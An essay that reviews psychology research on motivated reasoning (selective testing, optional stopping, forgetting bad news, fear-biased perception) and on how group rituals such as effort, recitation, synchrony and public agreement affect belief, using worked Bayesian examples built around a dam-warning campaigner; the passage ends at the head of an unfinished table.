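Klinowski and Paulsen (2013), in *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease*, offer a different explanation for some of the optimism. Huntington's damages brain areas that people need to notice their own impairments. Patients overestimate their own abilities but rate other people's accurately. They describe a study of people who already knew they carried the gene, in which half of those who developed visible symptoms did not notice them at first. Wanting to avoid a test result can hardly explain that, though wanting not to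 be ill yet might. They also point out that in the model, the share of people who claim to have no risk should never grow as the real risk grows. In the data, that share was highest among those with the most obvious symptoms.

Oster and colleagues argued against mental impairment as an explanation for their results, because estimates barely moved even among people with mild signs and confusion had little reason to push estimates consistently downwards. But someone who cannot perceive her own symptoms would give too low an estimate without being confused about the question. Klinowski and Paulsen cite research that found reduced awareness in carriers before diagnosis, many of them ten or more years away from it.

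The flat estimates are therefore weak evidence of motivated reasoning. The low rate of testing is better evidence that people avoid information. About half of those born at risk never had the gene, so damage from the disease cannot explain why they didn't take the test.

### Checking bad news harder

In *Motivated Skepticism* (1992), the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez told people they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put a drop of saliva on a test strip and waited to see whether it would turn green. Ditto and Lopez told some of them that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that it meant they did not. The strip was plain paper and never changed colour. People for whom an unchanged strip was bad news waited longer before accepting the result, and more of them repeated the test. The psychologist Dan Gilbert retold the experiment in a newspaper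 article quoted in Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*.

Repeating a test is usually a good idea, but repeating it only after bad news makes false reassurance more common. Suppose a test gives a false all-clear to 10% of people with an illness. If everyone who gets bad news repeats the test once and believes the second result, a tenth of the other 90% will get a false all-clear the second time. That brings the total to 19%, even though nobody has misread a result or invented an excuse. If everyone took the test twice and believed the second result regardless of the first, the figure would still be 10%.

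Surprise alone might also make a healthy student examine news of a deficiency more closely, but a student who was only surprised might be just as suspicious of unexpected good news.

*Post-test adverse psychological effects and coping mechanisms amongst HIV self-tested individuals* describes couples in Blantyre, Malawi, who tested themselves for HIV at home using fluid from the mouth. Many people there knew that HIV is found in blood, and some who received an unwelcome result used this as a reason to distrust the test. But when one partner tested positive and the other negative, both tended to doubt the negative result, which people who simply wanted good news would have accepted. Perhaps they had assumed that a couple must share the infection, and so doubted the result that surprised them.

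Ben Tappin, Leslie van der Leer and Ryan McKay tried to separate desire from expectation in *The Heart Trumps the Head* (2017). Before the 2016 American presidential election, they asked about 900 people which candidate they wanted to win and which they thought would win. Some people expected the candidate they disliked to win, so a poll could contradict their forecast while favouring the candidate they wanted. The researchers then randomly assigned people to read polling evidence that favoured either Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump, and asked for their forecasts again. People changed their forecasts more when the polls favoured the candidate they wanted. Whether the polls agreed with their earlier forecast made little difference.

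This is better evidence for the influence of desire than the saliva test, where the result people feared was also the one they did not expect. But prior beliefs may still have differed somewhat. A Trump supporter who thought pollsters missed many Trump voters had reason to take a poll showing Trump ahead especially seriously.

### Stopping at a convenient moment

Ditto and Lopez also asked people to judge a student's intelligence from a stack of cards, each with a piece of information about him. The information was damning, and people could stop whenever they had reached a firm conclusion. According to the account that Decision Science News quotes, people who liked the student kept turning over cards, while those who disliked him stopped after a few.

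Stopping early can have a large effect even if a person judges every item fairly. Suppose each new item of evidence on a claim is as likely to be favourable as unfavourable. A reader will look at up to nine items but stops as soon as the favourable ones outnumber the unfavourable. Half of such readers stop after the first item. Another eighth stop after the third, having seen one unfavourable item and then two favourable ones. In all, 75% finish with a favourable tally by the ninth item. The table compares these readers with readers who always finish all nine. The tally is the number of favourable items minus the number of unfavourable ones.

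| | Stops when ahead | Always reads nine |
|---|---|---|
| Finish with a favourable tally | 75% | 50% |
| Average tally of those who finish ahead | +1 | +2.5 |
| Average tally of those who finish behind | −3.1 | −2.5 |
| Average tally of all readers | 0 | 0 |
| Average number of items read | 3.9 | 9 |

Stopping early produces many tallies slightly in favor of the claim and fewer tallies heavily against it, and these cancel out. If a hundred people read this way, their tallies would add up to close to zero, but about 75 of them would vote that the evidence supported the claim and 25 that it didn't.

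Stopping a search early, when the evidence is favourable, doesn't mislead an ideal reasoner who counts every item she has found, though she learns less than she could have. Suppose an item is favourable 80% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false, so that each favourable item has a likelihood ratio of 4 and each unfavourable one a ratio of 1/4. A reader who stops with three favourable items and two unfavourable ones has a combined ratio of 4 × 4 × 4 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 4. Starting from even odds, she should be 80% confident. This holds even if she stopped because the favourable items were ahead, since her decision depended only on items she had already counted.

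Suppose she tells a friend only that she looked into the claim and the evidence supports it. The friend assumes she read all nine items. A majority of the nine would be favourable 98% of the time if the claim were true and 2% of the time if it were false, so he gives her verdict a likelihood ratio of 50 and becomes 98% confident. But someone who stops reading once favourable items outnumber unfavourable ones will report a favourable verdict 99% of the time if the claim is true and 25% of the time if it is false. The friend should therefore use a ratio of only 4, which would make him 80% confident.

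If he knew how she reads, he could correct for it. He should also take an unfavourable verdict from her very seriously, because she would almost never give one if the claim were true. Such a verdict is evidence against the claim by a factor of about 100 to 1.

The reader can end up in her friend's position. A year later she may have forgotten that she read just one article and remember only that she looked into the question and was satisfied with the answer.

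### Forgetting what was unwelcome

In *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs* (2020), Florian Zimmermann tested whether people forget bad news faster than good news. His subjects took an intelligence test and received incomplete feedback on how they ranked in a group. Some stated their beliefs about their rank soon afterwards, and others a month later. Good and bad feedback both changed beliefs at first, but after a month the effect of good feedback remained while much of the effect of bad feedback had gone. Subjects also remembered bad feedback less accurately than good feedback.

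An experiment that measures beliefs a few minutes after presenting the evidence would miss this. A person can sincerely give unwelcome evidence its full weight at first, then lose half of that weight by the following month. She would be no better off than someone who had discounted the evidence at the start. She would also find the error harder to notice, because she would correctly remember taking the evidence seriously.

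People could still recall at least some of the memories. Zimmermann showed that paying people for accuracy can reduce motivated errors in what they recall, according to Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*.

### What fear does to a judgement

Engelmann and colleagues tested whether fear of an outcome leads people to judge it less likely. This is hard to test by studying patients or voters, because they differ in what they know as well as in what they fear. The researchers therefore ran five experiments with 1,714 people, in which they could make either of two possible answers the feared one.

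In the first, 60 people in an Amsterdam laboratory saw striped patterns flash on a screen for 150 milliseconds each. They had to say whether each pattern tilted left or right, and could win money for accuracy. In some rounds a left-tilting pattern meant a possible electric shock, and in others a right-tilting one did. After a dangerous pattern, the shock came one time in three, at some point in the next eight seconds. Participants' answers did not affect the shock, so they had nothing to gain from calling a dangerous pattern safe, except perhaps feeling calmer for a few seconds.

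People were right about 72% of the time when the pattern was safe and 69% when it was dangerous. The other experiments ran online and replaced the shock with a loss of money. The gap is the difference in accuracy between safe and dangerous patterns, in percentage points.

| Experiment | Task | What people stood to suffer | Participants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Judge the tilt of one pattern | Electric shock | 60 | 4 |
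| 2 | Judge the tilt of one pattern | Loss of £0.10 or £5 | 221 | 17 |
| 3 | Judge the overall tilt of eight patterns | Loss of £1 | 426 | 4 |
| 4 | Judge whether 100 dots are mostly red or mostly blue | Loss of £1 | 407 | 8 |
| 5, described as losses | Judge the tilt of one pattern | Loss of £0.50 | 300 | 14 |
| 5, described as gains | Judge the tilt of one pattern | Missing a gain of £0.50 | 300 | −5 |

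Engelmann and colleagues checked two other explanations. People might have thought their answers controlled the losses, so that saying "left" could make a pattern safe. But 81% of those asked afterwards correctly said their answers had made no difference, and this group showed about the same bias as the rest. Fear might also have made people worse at the task overall. If so, their average accuracy should have been higher when no loss was possible. In the fourth experiment it was almost the same with and without the threat, and in the second it was only 2.7 points higher without it.

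#### Why ambiguity matters

The gap was larger for harder patterns in each of the first four experiments. With the electric shocks, it was about 8 points for the hardest patterns. For the easier ones, it was about 2.5 points, which was not clearly different from zero.

This result could mean that people deceive themselves more when the evidence is unclear, but it could also appear if fear always multiplied the odds by the same factor, as a motive does in Thaler's formula. Suppose that fear multiplies the odds of "safe" by 1.5. Someone who would otherwise think the pattern 50% likely to be safe now thinks it 60% likely, while someone who would otherwise be 95% sure it is safe moves only to 97%. Someone who would otherwise be 95% sure it is dangerous still thinks it dangerous. On either explanation, fear influences judgements most when the evidence is nearly balanced.

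#### Paying people to be accurate

If people trade comfort against accuracy, they should deceive themselves less when mistakes cost more. Engelmann and colleagues began with a model that makes this exact:

bias = 2σqZ / (M + 2λ)

Here σ is how much the person suffers from dread, q is the chance that a dangerous pattern brings the shock, and Z is how bad the shock is. M is the prize for accuracy. λ is how hard it is to talk oneself out of what one saw, and it rises as the evidence gets clearer. A larger prize should shrink the bias, and a worse shock should increase it.

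The results gave little support to either prediction. The prize was either €1 or €20 in the first experiment and either £0.05 or £10 in the third and fourth. People answered more slowly and reported concentrating harder when more was at stake, but in the first three experiments they became neither more accurate nor less biased. In the second, the gap was 16.6 points with a prize of £0.10 and 17.0 points with £8. When a pattern associated with a loss appeared in an £8 round, people were right 60% of the time, compared with 71% in rounds where no loss was possible. The difference cost them an expected 87 pence, about ten minutes' pay on the website that recruited them.

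Increasing the possible loss from £0.10 to £5 raised people's anxiety from 3.4 to 4.2 on a five-point scale. The gap grew by less than 3 points, which could easily be due to chance. We therefore can't safely assume that an outcome a thousand times worse would produce a much larger bias.

The fourth experiment gave people up to 40 seconds to look at the dots, long enough to improve their accuracy by counting some or all of them. About half said they never counted, 38% said they sometimes did and 9% said they always did. Those who always counted were right 88% of the time and showed little bias. The larger prize reduced the bias among those who sometimes counted but made no clear difference among those who never did. People chose whether to count, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but each person faced both prizes.

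Kunda found that accuracy goals make people think harder. Engelmann and colleagues' results suggest that this effort helps when it leads people to collect better evidence, but does little when they can only think harder about something they have already glimpsed. They replaced their first model with one in which people can deceive themselves without penalty up to a limit set by the clarity of the evidence, but cannot go beyond it. In the new model, a prize for accuracy can reduce the bias only by getting people to make the evidence clearer.

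This also weakens the idea from Rigoli's model that a reward for being right would reveal when someone's belief rests on a motive. Someone who is sincerely biased may keep giving the same answer however large the reward. In a 2012 study cited by Engelmann and colleagues, Simmons and Massey found that football fans remained too optimistic about their team even when they could earn up to $50 for accuracy.

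#### Losses, gains and people who expect the worst

The fifth experiment gave two groups the same expected payout, about £8, but described it differently. One group started with £16 and lost £0.50 for each pattern of one kind. The other started with nothing and gained £0.50 for each pattern of the other kind. The first group called losing patterns safe, as before. The second showed a slight bias in the opposite direction and was less accurate when a pattern meant a gain.

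People also reported more anxiety and less excitement when the money was described as a loss rather than a gain. Engelmann and colleagues think earlier experiments may have produced such mixed evidence of wishful thinking because they mostly offered people gains. They cite a 2007 review by Krizan and Windschitl, which found that people's wishes affected their predictions of outcomes but found no effect on the probabilities they stated.

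The pessimism in the second group may have been a form of insurance. Someone who says she did not see a winning pattern collects a prize for accuracy if she won nothing. People who described themselves as fond of risk, and so had less use for insurance, showed little of this pessimism.

Anxiety is a plausible cause of the bias, but the evidence is inconclusive. People who reported more anxiety about losing money tended to be more biased, but the link was weak. Describing money as a loss may also affect people in ways other than making them anxious.

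Individuals differed a good deal. People who showed a large bias in one half of the rounds usually showed one in the other half too (the correlation was around 0.5). Most people leaned towards the comforting answer, but some consistently leaned towards the frightening one. People who say they expect the worst to avoid disappointment tended to show less of the bias, though this was clear only after Engelmann and colleagues excluded participants who had found the instructions difficult. So even when an outcome is purely bad for someone, we cannot safely predict which way they will err.

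### The dispute over good news and bad news

The broader and widely known claim that people in general learn more from good news than from bad owes much to a 2011 experiment by Tali Sharot and colleagues. The researchers asked people to estimate their own chances of various misfortunes, told them how often each one happens to people like them, and then asked again. People changed their estimates more when the true rate was lower than they had guessed than when it was higher.

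Punit Shah and colleagues argued in 2016 that someone with no bias could produce the same pattern. Suppose a woman thinks that 40% of people get a certain illness, but puts her own risk at 25% because her healthy habits halve her odds. She then learns that only 30% of people get it. The experimenters would count this as bad news, because 30% is higher than her estimate for herself. But the general rate is lower than she thought, so Bayes' rule requires her to lower her own estimate to 18%. The experiment would then record her as having responded to bad news by becoming more optimistic.

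The same mistake can happen in reverse for someone who thinks she is at greater risk than most. If people who think they are safer than average outnumber those who think they are at greater risk, the errors will not cancel out, and people will seem to ignore bad news.

Jason Burton, Shah and others supported this criticism in *Optimism Where There Is None* (2022). They found the same lopsided pattern when the life events were neither good nor bad, so a preference for good news could not have caused it there.

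Engelmann and colleagues add that the original experiments did not vary people's motives, whereas their own did, by changing which pattern was dangerous. The problem with Sharot's method doesn't affect studies like that of Möbius and colleagues, where experimenters knew exactly how strong the feedback was, but later studies of that kind have had mixed results. The evidence doesn't show that people discount every kind of bad news.

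#### When people already feel threatened

Neil Garrett, Sharot and colleagues reported in *Updating Beliefs under Perceived Threat* (2018) that the preference for good news disappears when people feel threatened. In the laboratory, they made some volunteers anxious before asking them how likely various misfortunes were and telling them the true rates. These volunteers took in more of the bad news than usual. The researchers found a similar pattern in on-duty firefighters, whose anxiety varied naturally.

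They used much the same method that Shah and Burton criticise, so it is doubtful that the calm volunteers were biased to begin with. The difference between calm and anxious volunteers is harder to dismiss, since a flaw in the method should affect both groups. A threat may well make people more receptive to bad news, whether that removes a bias or creates a new one.

Engelmann and colleagues found that a threat made people less willing to see danger. This seems to contradict Garrett's result, but the studies used threats differently. Garrett's volunteers were anxious about one thing and then learned about the risks of others. In Engelmann's experiments, people feared the thing they had to judge, and could feel better straight away by deciding that it wasn't there. Someone who lives below a dam and has just heard of a flood elsewhere may pay more attention to every kind of warning. But when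 she sees a faint mark on her own dam that might be a crack, her fear may lead her to decide that it is only a stain.

No experiment has directly compared these two kinds of fear, so this explanation for the differing results is only a guess. If it is right, an observer cannot predict whether a frightened person or community will overestimate or underestimate a danger without also knowing whether the fear came from the danger itself.

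### A conclusion that is both dreaded and cherished

In nearly all of these experiments, people wanted to avoid a conclusion because it was bad news for them. They expected a painful shock or hoped not to have an enzyme deficiency, but their reputations and friendships didn't depend on what they believed about either. The engineer who has spent fifteen years warning about a dam has a reason to welcome a clean inspection, because it suggests the dam is safe, but also a reason to resist it, because it contradicts those warnings.

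The voters who expected their own candidate to lose come closest to her position, since they too believed something they did not want to be true. They became less pessimistic when they saw encouraging polls. But they had little invested in their forecast and lost nothing by changing it. Someone who had published a book predicting the defeat might have read the same polls differently.

The experiment with the Niffites and the Luppites has the opposite limitation, because it gave people a theory of their own but no reason to fear that it was true.

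It is also unclear whether the bias in these brief tasks is closely related to how people think about large, distant dangers. An earlier version of the electric-shock paper, Engelmann, LeBreton and colleagues (2022), found no correlation between a person's bias and how much they worried about climate change.

An experimenter cannot randomly assign people to spend fifteen years warning of a disaster, but she could recruit people who have done so and others who hold the same belief but have nothing invested in it. She could then give both groups equally strong reassuring and alarming evidence. If attachment outweighs dread, the campaigners should give less weight to the reassuring evidence than to the alarming evidence, and the gap should be wider than in the other group. She would also need to question them again a month later, in case they accept the reassuring evidence at first and then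 forget it.

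## How to judge what a ritual does to a belief

Suppose the engineer who has spent fifteen years warning about the dam holds a vigil every winter with her fellow campaigners. They climb a hill in the cold, sing, listen to her speak, and then each say aloud that the dam will fail. Some of them have sold their houses in the valley at a loss. If a member comes home more certain that the dam will fail, the cause might be the hard climb, the neighbours who sold their homes, the singing, the speaker, or hearing everyone agree.

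Psychologists have studied most of these influences separately. But they usually measured something other than belief, such as how much people liked a group or whether they spoke up in it, so we can learn less from their results about how people weigh evidence than it may seem.

### Effort

People who go through a painful initiation often think highly of the group they joined. This doesn't show that the pain changed their minds, because people who cared little about joining would have stayed away. In *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group* (1959), Aronson and Mills avoided this problem by choosing at random who would go through the unpleasant initiation.

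Aronson and Mills recruited 63 college women to join a discussion group on the psychology of sex. To show that they would not be too embarrassed, a third of the women first had to read obscene words and two explicit passages aloud to the experimenter. Another third read milder words, such as "virgin", and the rest read nothing. Each woman then listened over headphones to what she believed was the group's live discussion. It was actually a recording about the sexual behaviour of animals, which the researchers had made as dull as they could.

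The women rated the discussion and the people in it on 17 scales, with a maximum total of 255. Their totals averaged 195 after the embarrassing test, 171 after the mild test and 167 after no test. Aronson and Mills explained the difference by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort that people feel, and are driven to remove, when their beliefs conflict with each other or with their actions. A woman who has suffered to join a boring group can feel better by deciding that the group is interesting, which psychologists call effort justification.

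The women came to like a group more, but nobody asked whether they believed what the group said. Similarly, the climb might make a campaigner fonder of the vigil without making her any surer about the dam.

The experiment had only 21 women in each condition. Kamau (2013) repeated it with 70 people in *What does being initiated severely into a group do* and found that the effect of a severe initiation depended on whether people also received a reward for completing it. Evidence from real groups gives the theory less support. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a commentary on dissonance research, reports that hazing in student fraternities does not predict greater solidarity.

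#### Saying what one doubts

A member who privately doubts the engineer's warning may still join in when everyone says that the dam will fail. Dissonance theory also predicts that she will become more convinced if she speaks freely, because that removes the conflict between her words and her doubts. She has no need to change her mind if someone orders her to speak, since the order gives her an excuse.

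Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues tested this prediction in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (2024), with 4,898 students in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. Most laboratories asked students to write arguments for raising their own tuition fees. The experimenter simply told some students to begin, but reminded others that writing was entirely up to them and asked for their consent. A third group wrote about other policies the university might consider.

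Afterwards, students rated their support for the unpopular policy from 1 to 9. Those who freely argued for it averaged 2.60, those told to argue for it averaged 2.66, and those who wrote about something else averaged 2.14. Having a choice made no difference, even though students in the free-choice group felt much freer to refuse. The experiment that Vaidis and colleagues modeled their study on had reported a very large effect, 2.4 standard deviations, with only ten people in each condition.

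Arguing for the policy moved students towards it by about half a point, whether or not they felt free. This could be a kind of dissonance, but they may also have persuaded themselves by thinking of good arguments. Students who wrote against their own views felt more conflicted than the others. But those who felt most conflicted ended up least favourable to the policy, the opposite of what dissonance theory predicts.

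This large replication is most relevant to the member who recites a claim she doubts. It suggests that her belief might shift a little, but this is uncertain because the students had to think up their own arguments, while she only repeats a sentence. The replication did not test effort justification, so it neither confirms nor refutes Aronson and Mills. It also did not test how people react when a prediction fails, the kind of dissonance made famous by a flying-saucer group in 1954.

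### Costly displays

People can easily say things they don't believe, so someone who believed everything she heard would be easy to exploit. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in 2009 that people therefore learn more readily from those whose actions back up their words. He drew attention to costly displays, actions that would be a serious sacrifice for someone who did not hold the belief they express, such as selling a house below the dam at a loss. Henrich suggested that demanding rituals help to spread beliefs because newcomers see others making sacrifices for what they say they believe.

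It is reasonable to pay attention to such displays, but they are direct evidence only of what a person believes. Suppose a neighbour has a 60% chance of believing the warning if the dam is failing and a 40% chance if it is sound, so that his belief has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Suppose also that 20% of believers sell their houses and only 1% of other people do. A sale would be strong evidence that he is sincere, since believers are 20 times as likely to sell. But it would be much weaker evidence that the dam is failing, because the chance that he sells is 12.4% if the dam is failing (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.01) and 8.6% if it is sound, a ratio of only 1.44.

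If he merely said that he believed the warning, the ratio would be even lower, about 1.08 if 90% of believers and 60% of doubters would say so at a meeting. The sale is better evidence than his words, but no sacrifice can push the ratio above 1.5, because a sacrifice can show that he is sincere but not that he knows more about dams.

In 2017, Jonathan Lanman and Michael Buhrmester surveyed Americans and found that those who had more often seen people make sacrifices for their religion while growing up were more likely to believe in God. This fits Henrich's theory, but parents who make such sacrifices probably also teach their religion more and pass it on in other ways. The finding also doesn't show how these people respond to evidence against their beliefs.

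A display can also affect the person who makes it. The neighbour who sold his house at a loss would have to admit a costly mistake if the dam proved sound, so he has a new motive to doubt a clean inspection.

### Moving and singing together

Singing, chanting, marching and dancing in time are common in rituals around the world. *The cultural evolutionary trade-off of ritualistic synchrony* (Gelfand, Caluori and colleagues, 2020) reviews many experiments in which people who moved or chanted in time with each other cooperated more and felt closer afterwards. It also describes less welcome effects. In one experiment, people who had moved in time were more likely to choose the products most others preferred instead of the ones they liked best themselves. In another, they were more willing to grind up live pill bugs when an experimenter told them to.

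Gelfand and colleagues added two experiments of their own. In the first, 149 people in small groups walked around a campus, either in step with the experimenter or at their own pace, and each group then wrote a story together. The groups that had walked in step wrote less creative stories, but the stories were not shorter or simpler.

The second experiment is more relevant to contrary evidence. In it, 278 people in 80 groups of three or four chanted one-syllable words for six minutes. In some groups everyone chanted the same words, and in the others each person chanted different ones. Each group then had to choose between companies. The experimenters had given one randomly chosen member more complete information than the rest, so that this person had good reason to disagree with the others.

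| What the better-informed member did | After chanting the same words | After chanting different words |
|---|---|---|
| Shared her extra information | 45% | 79% |
| Argued at least once for her own choice | 79% | 100% |
| Average number of times she repeated her arguments | 2.2 | 3.4 |

In these groups, the better-informed member may have judged her information well but kept it to herself. The others could not weigh it because they had not heard it, so the group might decide as though the evidence did not exist, even if nobody gave it too little weight.

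The silence can mislead them in another way. Suppose each group thinks there is a 50% chance that someone present knows something awkward. If that person would usually speak up 79% of the time, and nobody does, the others should lower the chance to about 17%. If she would speak up only 45% of the time after singing with the group, they should lower it only to about 35%. A group that has just sung together but still assumes the usual rate will therefore put the chance that someone is holding something back at 17%, about half what it should be.

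The difference in sharing was large, but it comes from a single experiment with strangers who had no shared conviction to protect. Mogan Naidu (2021), in *Aligning bodies and minds*, notes that several attempts to replicate key studies of synchrony have failed, while Gelfand and colleagues point to meta-analyses that support its effects on cohesion and cooperation. There is less evidence that synchrony suppresses dissent than that it brings people closer.

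In a real community, it would help to compare how often members raise facts that count against the belief after a ceremony and at an ordinary meeting. If they are equally quiet at both, the ceremony is probably not the cause.

### Attention to errors

Ritual might also make people less likely to notice when something is wrong. Schjodt, Sørensen and colleagues (2013), in *Cognitive resource depletion in religious interactions*, argue that three common features of religious gatherings leave people less able to think for themselves about what is happening. Participants have to hold back their emotions, they watch or perform actions with no obvious practical purpose, and they listen to a charismatic authority. The researchers propose that each feature interferes with executive function, the mental abilities people use to plan and to control their attention.

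This is a theory about how several findings fit together, and part of the evidence behind it has since weakened. In 2016, Martin Hagger led 23 laboratories in trying to replicate a closely related effect, that effort uses up a limited supply of self-control, and they found almost no effect.

The evidence on charisma comes from a 2011 brain-imaging study by Uffe Schjoedt and colleagues. According to *The Neuroscience of Religious and Spiritual Practices*, a systematic review, Christians showed less activity in frontal regions involved in executive function when they listened to speakers they believed could heal people. The review interprets this as a suspension of critical evaluation. That may be right, but relaxation or absorption might also reduce activity there. A more direct test would have the same speaker make several factual mistakes, and compare how many listeners noticed when they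 believed he had special powers and when they did not.

Hobson, Bonk and Inzlicht (2017), in *Rituals decrease the neural response to performance failure*, studied ritual movements without a leader, a group or a belief. For a week, 22 students practised a fixed sequence of hand movements and deep breaths at home, which the experimenters never called a ritual. Another 26 students spent the same time touching moving blocks on a screen. Everyone then came to a laboratory and pressed one key whenever they saw the letter M and another whenever they saw W, as fast as they could. They did their movements once more and repeated the task. Throughout, the experimenters recorded an electrical signal that the brain produces within a tenth of a second of a mistake.

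The signal fell from 4.9 to 1.2 microvolts in the ritual group and stayed at about 2.2 in the other group. The two groups did not clearly differ after the ritual, and much of the fall came from the ritual group's higher starting point, which may have been due to chance. The ritual group made about as many mistakes as the other group and felt no calmer.

Even if the effect is real, hitting the wrong key is very different from being wrong about a dam. The students saw an on-screen message straight after each mistake, but a campaigner may wait decades to find out whether she was right, and in the meantime has to notice for herself that the evidence has changed. The experiment does not show whether someone who is less upset by mistakes would overlook them more often or find it easier to admit them.

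### Hearing everyone agree

A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. If each campaigner told the engineer privately that the dam would fail, they might all agree without knowing that they agreed. Once they have said so in front of one another, each campaigner knows what the others said and that they heard her say it too.

A reader commenting on Ribbonfarm's 2015 essay *Ritual Epistemology* similarly suggests that ritual is good at getting people to accept a shared version of reality. When a court solemnly pronounces a guilty verdict, for example, everyone starts to treat the defendant as a convicted criminal.

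Common knowledge makes doubt harder to express. Before the vigil, a member with doubts could suppose that others had them too. Afterwards, she knows that voicing them would contradict what everyone has heard everyone say, including herself. But the vigil has made it common knowledge only that people said the words. Ten people could each say them despite private doubts and go home believing that they were the only one who had any. If every member would have joined in regardless of what they thought, their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and gives her no evidence about the dam.

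#### Counting the same evidence twice

Even when everyone is sincere, people can easily overestimate how strongly their agreement supports a belief. Suppose ten people at the vigil have each studied the dam separately, and each one's opinion is 1.5 times as likely if the dam is failing as if it is sound. Because the opinions are independent, all ten together are 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58, times as likely if the dam is failing. A newcomer who started at 50% should then be 98% sure that it is failing.

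Now suppose all ten took their view from the engineer's report without checking it. Anyone who knows what the report concluded learns nothing more about the dam from hearing ten people repeat it. Together their views are worth 1.5, the same as the report alone, so the newcomer should be only 60% sure. The table adds two cases in between and at the bottom.

| How ten people came to agree aloud | Combined likelihood ratio | Newcomer's probability, from 50% |
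|---|---|---|
| Each studied the dam independently | 58 | 98% |
| They relied on three independent reports | 3.4 | 77% |
| They all relied on one report | 1.5 | 60% |
| They would have said the same whatever they thought | 1 | 50% |

At the vigil, all four cases look and sound the same. To tell them apart, the newcomer has to ask each person how they reached their view and trace the answers back to people who examined the dam. Someone who started from the engineer's report but checked her measurements has added some evidence of his own, so ten people who did this may count as more than 1.5 independent opinions, while ten who only found the report convincing count as little more than one.

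Counting one source ten times is a different mistake from discounting contrary evidence. Suppose a thorough inspection then finds the dam sound, with a likelihood ratio of 1/10. A newcomer who correctly started from 60% should fall to 13%, but one who wrongly started from 98% falls only to 85%, even if she gives the inspection its full weight. She would look stubborn to an outsider, though she weighed the inspection correctly and her mistake was to count each voice at the vigil as separate evidence.

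Repeating the ritual can make this worse. Suppose she counts the engineer's report only once at each vigil but treats every vigil as new evidence. Each vigil multiplies her odds by 1.5, so six multiply them by about 11. This more than offsets the inspection's effect on her odds, even if nobody has learned anything new about the dam in those six years.

### How a ritual could improve judgement

People often accept a fact without acting on it. Someone who lives below a dam might agree with inspectors that it has a 1% chance of failing this year and still never learn the way to higher ground. A ceremony where people read out the names of those who died in an earlier flood might make her take that risk seriously. If she then goes home and learns the route, the ritual has made her behaviour better fit a belief she already had good reason to hold.

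She learns nothing new about this dam from the names, so her estimate should still be 1%. If she now thinks the chance is 10%, the ceremony has distorted her judgment. She can check by writing down her estimate the day before the ceremony and again the day after. If a speaker presents new evidence, some change is reasonable, but she should be able to say which fact caused it.

This defence of ritual also depends on the fact remaining true. If the owners rebuild the dam and the risk falls to almost nothing, a ceremony that repeats the old words will sustain a fear that now has little basis.

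A group could instead build a ritual around changing one's mind. At each vigil, members might describe something they used to believe about the dam and the evidence that made them give it up. If Henrich is right about costly displays, newcomers would learn more from watching the engineer withdraw a warning that had made her reputation than from hearing her praise open-mindedness. But members might get used to confessing only trivial errors, and none of the experiments above tested such a ritual.

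Ribbonfarm uses courts as an example of ceremony and the search for truth working together. Witnesses swear an oath, and lawyers must follow elaborate rules about what they may ask. One rule guards against the double counting described above. If Alice hears Bob say that a traffic light was red, she generally can't testify to his words as proof that it was red. Bob has to come to court and answer questions himself. The same would apply to ten people who had all heard Bob, so his one observation wouldn't be counted ten times.

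Another commenter on the essay objects that rules of evidence are a procedure and hardly a ritual. This seems right, since the rule about Bob would work just as well without a robe or a gavel, though the ceremony might make people more willing to obey the rule and accept the result. But the essay concedes that courts exist mainly to settle disputes with a result people regard as final, and that they may be no better at finding the truth than a much stranger system. Getting people to treat a question as settled is useful after a trial but a disadvantage when new evidence about a dam is still arriving.

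### The experiment nobody has done

None of the experiments on effort, recitation, synchrony or attention to errors measured how much weight people gave to evidence against a belief. Hong, Zhang and Wang (2025) came closest in *Evidential Vulnerability of Religious Beliefs in the Context of Petitionary Prayers*. They studied prayers that ask for something specific, so the believer can see whether she gets it.

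In one study, Christians, Muslims, Hindus, worshippers of local Chinese deities and non-believers read short stories in which someone prays for a result, such as a parent's recovery from cancer. Participants then rated how much the person's belief in God or gods would rise or fall if the prayer succeeded and if it failed. About 220 people took part in China, and 900 in an online survey. In a second online survey, 600 believers imagined themselves praying.

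Believers mostly expected faith to rise more after a successful prayer than it would fall after a failed one. Muslims expected it to rise slightly even when the prayer failed, and some explained in interviews that God may be testing the believer. Christians in the online surveys expected other Christians to lose some faith after a failed prayer, but expected their own faith to grow a little.

If a believer's confidence rises more after a prayer seems to work than it falls after one seems to fail, this is not always a sign of bias. Suppose 10% of patients survive a certain cancer, and that prayer would raise this to 20% if God answered it. A recovery would then have a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of God's help, and a death would have a ratio of 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. A fair-minded believer should therefore change their confidence much more after a recovery than after a death.

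The same reasoning does not work for air travel. Planes nearly always land safely whether or not anyone prays, so a safe landing should have almost no effect on belief. Yet participants, especially Christians and Muslims, expected a safe landing to strengthen faith considerably. Hong and colleagues suggest that the event's emotional importance mattered more to participants than its probability. On the standard assumptions Dorst describes, it is also irrational to expect one's belief to rise whatever happens. However, participants may have meant that their devotion would grow rather than that God would seem more probable.

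Hong and colleagues stress that they measured what people imagine would happen to belief, and that some participants may have wanted to show loyalty. They also did not assign anyone to pray or not to pray. Their results therefore can't show whether prayer itself changes how a believer responds when things go wrong.

#### Assigning people to a ritual

An experimenter could test this with groups that already hold a ritual about a shared conclusion. She would randomly assign each group to hold it this week or next week. The groups that wait would spend the same evening at a social event with the same people, food and speech, but without the climbing, singing or reciting. Both events would include the speech so that she could separate the effect of the ritual from the effect of the engineer's arguments.

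The next day, everyone would privately take a test like the one Tappin and colleagues used, judging claims for and against the conclusion before and after a signal of known reliability. If the signal is right four times in five, the experimenter can rearrange the discount formula to find the weight each person gave it:

w = log(new odds / old odds) / log(likelihood ratio)

For example, a member who is 80% sure of a claim should fall to 50% after a signal that it is false. If she falls only to 67%, her w is 1/2. The experimenter would average w separately for welcome and unwelcome signals, then compare the gap between the two averages after the ritual with the gap after the social event. These invented results show why the experimenter needs both.

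| | Confidence in the conclusion | w for welcome signals | w for unwelcome signals | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
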